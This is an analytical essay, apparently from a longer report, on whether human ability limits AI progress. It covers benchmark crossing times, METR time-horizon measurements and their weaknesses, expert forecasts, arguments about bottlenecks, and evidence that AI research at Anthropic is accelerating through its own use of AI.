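Comprehension can still limit discovery in less direct ways. Somebody has to understand a formal statement well enough to know that it expresses the intended question. If nobody could, people would have little reason to believe that a proof checked in Lean answered that question. People also choose most of the problems, and they are unlikely to ask a question that depends on a concept they lack, even if a machine could answer it. In Alpöge's case, a person's understanding was part of the method, because he recognised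 which earlier ideas belonged together.

People may not keep these remaining tasks either. Impagliazzo observed that researchers used to do both the solving and the less glamorous work of verifying and explaining. He expects AI to take over much or most of the solving and leave people the verifying and explaining, but perhaps only until next year. If machines also learn to choose good questions and state them correctly, they could keep making discoveries that people have no part in and do not understand. A proof could still be useful then, as AlphaFold's predictions are, but mathematicians would no longer be able to explain why the result is true.

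## Trends, surveys and forecasts beyond the human level

If human ability were a ceiling for machines, their progress should slow as they approach it. The research group AI Impacts has measured how long programs took to cross the human range, which runs from a beginner's performance on a task to that of the best living person.

### Crossing the human range

Chess players have Elo ratings, calculated from their game results. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% against them. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a beginner at about 800 and the highest human rating on record at 2882. AI Impacts also published *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) and *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020). The ImageNet report covers image recognition, where the range runs from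 an untrained person to a trained one.

| Task | Years to reach the bottom of the range | Years to cross it | Years of further progress, to 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 0 | about 49 | about 11 |
| Go | up to 19 | more than 30 | 3 |
| Image recognition | more than 14 | 3 | 5 |

AI Impacts also found that programs for StarCraft took about twenty years to get from beginner to high professional level.

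Programs passed the best people in chess and Go and kept improving, so the top human level was not a barrier in either game. The total time programs took to cross the human range doesn't show whether progress slowed on the way, since chess programs could have spent most of their 49 years on the last few hundred rating points. The top of the range also moves, and AI Impacts notes that the human record in chess is probably higher than it would have been if players had not learned from programs.

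The choice of tasks is a bigger problem. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a project inspired by AI Impacts, quotes the group's original prompt, which covered only skills where machines had already surpassed people. Suppose programs crossed the human range on five tasks out of ten and stayed below the best people on the other five. A list of crossing times would include only the first five, so it would show no ceiling. The data therefore show that human ability doesn't limit machines at every task, but they can't rule out a limit at some. AI Impacts' *Range of human performance* adds draughts and the diagnosis of an eye disease, which are also narrow tasks.

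### Measuring above the best person

Chess programs can earn ratings far above any person's because they can play one another, but most tests have a maximum score. In the ImageNet test, a program scores a point for each picture if one of its five guesses is right, so no program can score above 100%. ARC-AGI-3 gives no extra marks for using fewer actions than the second-best person. FrontierMath Tier 4 can no longer separate the best models, now that one has solved nearly all of it.

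Even below the top mark, a score may not show how fast a system is improving. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that nobody has a scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same amount of warming. Suppose three successive models succeed on 50%, 90% and 98% of a test. The gains are 40 points and then 8, which looks like a sharp slowdown, but the failure rate falls from 50% to 10% to 2%, a fivefold reduction each time. Both descriptions are correct, so a curve that flattens near the human level is weak evidence of a ceiling unless there is an independent reason to prefer one scale.

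### Measuring tasks by human working time

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a scale with no top mark. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR times skilled people on each task and fits a curve to the model's results. One way to write such a curve is

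$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $P(t)$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If $h$ is 16 hours and $\beta$ is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of four-hour tasks. The 2025 paper found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024.

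A long time horizon is easy to misread. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how hard a task is, and that agents usually finish much sooner than people do. A thousand one-hour problems still count as one-hour tasks. The human times come from people with little knowledge of the project, such as new contractors, and someone who knew the code well might need much less time. The tasks are mostly in programming and related fields. In a January note, METR (2026) put horizons for visual computer use at 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks.

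The scale also stops working once models can do nearly all the tasks. To find a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and its suite had few of those left. METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 took people eight hours or more. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

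Errors in the human times also affect the estimated horizons. In March METR (2026) estimated that correcting for them might cut the 50% horizons of the strongest models by about 30%, though it could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. The trend is more certain than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis could not test whether more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks, a pattern that might also change the doubling time.

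Adding longer tasks helps only for a while. To time two people on each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours, METR would need 3,200 hours of specialists' work. A task that no person could finish has no human working time, so it can't be placed on the scale at all. Time horizons can measure machines' progress on longer and longer human work, but not what Bostrom calls quality superintelligence.

### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgement

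On 20 November 2026, METR published a new suite that includes much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about one working week, and that time horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

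The new tasks that call for judgement gave a different result. In one, models designed tests of AI systems, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet METR rated the test designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Presumably a design can meet a minimum standard without being useful.

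These results are good evidence that models are still worse than skilled people at such work. As with expert ratings of research ideas, the method would become less reliable if models surpassed the judges.

### The Epoch index and everyday research

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. By Epoch AI's figures, the best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 10 points a year in the first period and 16 in the second, with no sign of a slowdown near the human level. But the index shares the biases of its benchmarks. Epoch AI found acceleration mostly on measures of programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

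In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compares such measures with records of what agents do inside AI companies. He cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon, so the 17 points between GPT-5 and Astra would mean tasks about ten times as long. From data that OpenAI and Google published, he estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The task lengths projected from the index are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. He adds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly from June to October than the projections implied.

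Part of the gap arises because the measures are based on different people's time. METR's contractors start without knowledge of the project, and Naam reports estimates that an expert in the field could be up to ten times as fast. A tenfold correction would reduce the gap to about threefold at OpenAI and fourfold at Google. The rest probably arises because the work is messier than METR's tasks, which critics had already called unrealistic. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that a computer scores all the tasks, few of them punish mistakes and none requires dealing with other agents. He also considers the sample of people too small and unrepresentative.

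The choice of 80% as the threshold matters too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for two groups of research tasks. The last two rows below are a rough calculation that applies the curve above to those rates, treating the tasks as about 2.8 and 5.7 hours long:

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
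| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew by a factor of more than two and a half in seven months, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. The calculation extrapolates far from two data points, so its close match with Naam's figure is partly luck. But it shows how both camps can be right, since agents became much better at long tasks and still failed too many short ones.

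Some failures may have little to do with a task's length. Suppose 15% of requests are too ambiguous for anyone to complete. To succeed on 80% of all requests, an agent would need to succeed on 94% of the others. With $\beta = 1$, it could do that only on tasks up to a sixteenth as long as its 50% horizon, instead of a quarter. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for such requests and still found a large gap. Success also varied by the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

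Naam's analysis is a good reason not to treat benchmark trends as forecasts of what machines will do in a workplace. But it is poor evidence for a ceiling at the human level, because the machines he describes fail at tasks well within human ability.

### What researchers expect

AI Impacts has also asked AI researchers what would follow human-level AI. It sent its 2022 survey to people who had published at two leading conferences, and 738 of them, or about 17%, replied. The survey defined high-level machine intelligence as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median estimates were a 10% chance of machine intelligence "vastly better than humans at all professions" within two years of that point and a 60% chance within thirty years.

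The typical respondent seems to have expected machines to go well past people, but not at once. The wording weakens this reading because the question's definition of vastly better machines included those that were either vastly more capable or vastly cheaper. Someone who expected machines only to match people's abilities, at a thousandth of the cost, could have answered 100%. People who replied may also have had stronger views than those who didn't.

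Survey forecasts of automation depend heavily on whether the question asks about tasks or occupations. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 people, the combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047. For automating every occupation, the equivalent date was 2116, although an occupation consists largely of tasks. Individual respondents also disagreed by many decades.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median forecast date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records. These forecasts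 concern when machines would reach a high human level, not how far they would surpass it. The panel answered before that autumn's results in mathematics.

### Environment, text and experiments

In *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), François Chollet gives a general reason to expect a slowdown. He argues that intelligence develops through a body, an environment and a culture, and is not a quantity stored in a brain. Most of what people can do depends on tools and knowledge that others left behind. He notes that people with extraordinary test scores rarely have matching achievements, and infers that their circumstances limit them. In his view, a machine with a better "brain" would face the same limit and could advance only as fast as the civilisation around it. He adds that science already resembles a system that improves itself, yet its progress has stayed roughly steady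 while its resources have grown enormously.

Chollet's argument is stronger against a sudden intelligence explosion than against superhuman machines in general. AlphaGo Zero surpassed all human players in an environment that contained only the rules of Go. Machines can also build their own culture, since thousands of agents can share every result and proof they produce. The argument therefore depends on how much machines can learn from their environment, and how quickly.

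Language models may run short of text first. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human text is around 300 trillion tokens, and that developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. A developer who trained on 15 trillion tokens and doubled the amount every year would reach that total in a little over four years. Developers can also train models by rewarding good outputs, so the shortage should matter most in fields where outputs are hard to check reliably.

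Slow experiments could limit even a machine that needs no text. If thinking takes up a fraction $p$ of a project and a machine does that part $s$ times faster, the whole project speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}.$$

If experiments take 40% of a project's time, $p$ is 0.6, and even infinitely fast thinking would make the project only 2.5 times as fast. A better researcher might lower that share by needing fewer experiments, but some experiments take years no matter who runs them.

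### When AI improves AI

AI systems could overcome some of these limits by speeding up research on AI itself, a process called recursive self-improvement. In 2026, Tom Cunningham and eight other economists modelled this feedback loop by dividing it into separate effects, such as how much a more capable model speeds up the search for better algorithms. They ask whether the loop is strong enough to keep accelerating.

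Suppose each doubling of a model's ability makes research 60% faster but leaves 40% more work to do before the next doubling. The next doubling then takes $1.4/1.6$, or 87.5%, of the time. If the first one took four months, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than three years, which is impossible, so some other limit would have to stop the process. If the two percentages are swapped, each doubling takes 14% longer than the last and progress slows down. Economists have measured falling research productivity in other fields, which is a reason to take the second case seriously.

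Nobody knows which case applies. In a July note, two of the paper's authors call its estimates a very loose first draft and say the effect of capability on algorithmic progress is the most uncertain (METR, 2026). They consider whether shortages of data, computing power or experiments might make an acceleration fizzle out, but they do not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

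Easy gains may also run out. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. If the robot reaches only the low branches, the harvest speeds up at first and then depends again on people with ladders. A taller robot would change that, so a burst of progress could be a one-time gain or the start of a longer period of growth.

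The best direct evidence comes from a METR report of 5 November 2026. Four researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that progress there, as measured by well-specified tests, was roughly twice as fast as in previous years, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that METR put the range at 1.3 to 3 times and, as its best guess, attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. On a simple reading, progress without that help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as in previous years, instead of twice as fast. Some well-informed people had expected a much smaller speed-up. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

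The figure has serious weaknesses. "Twice as fast" means twice as many points a year on Anthropic's internal index, and Lewis's objection applies to that index too. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. METR concluded that extra computing power does not explain it, but outsiders cannot compare the two analyses properly because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning. The redacted parts include the analysis of bottlenecks, which is directly relevant to whether the acceleration can continue.

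The report nevertheless changed forecasts. Mother Jones quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, saying an intelligence explosion now seems likely in 2027 after all. It also notes that most people in the field who fear extreme risks still expect them in a few years, not months. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a system that fully automates AI research by the end of 2027 at somewhat under half, and worries that others now treat that outcome as the default. METR's range is wide enough to allow for this disagreement. At 1.3 times the old pace, Anthropic would make two years' worth of its earlier progress in about 18 months, and at 3 times the old pace, in eight months.
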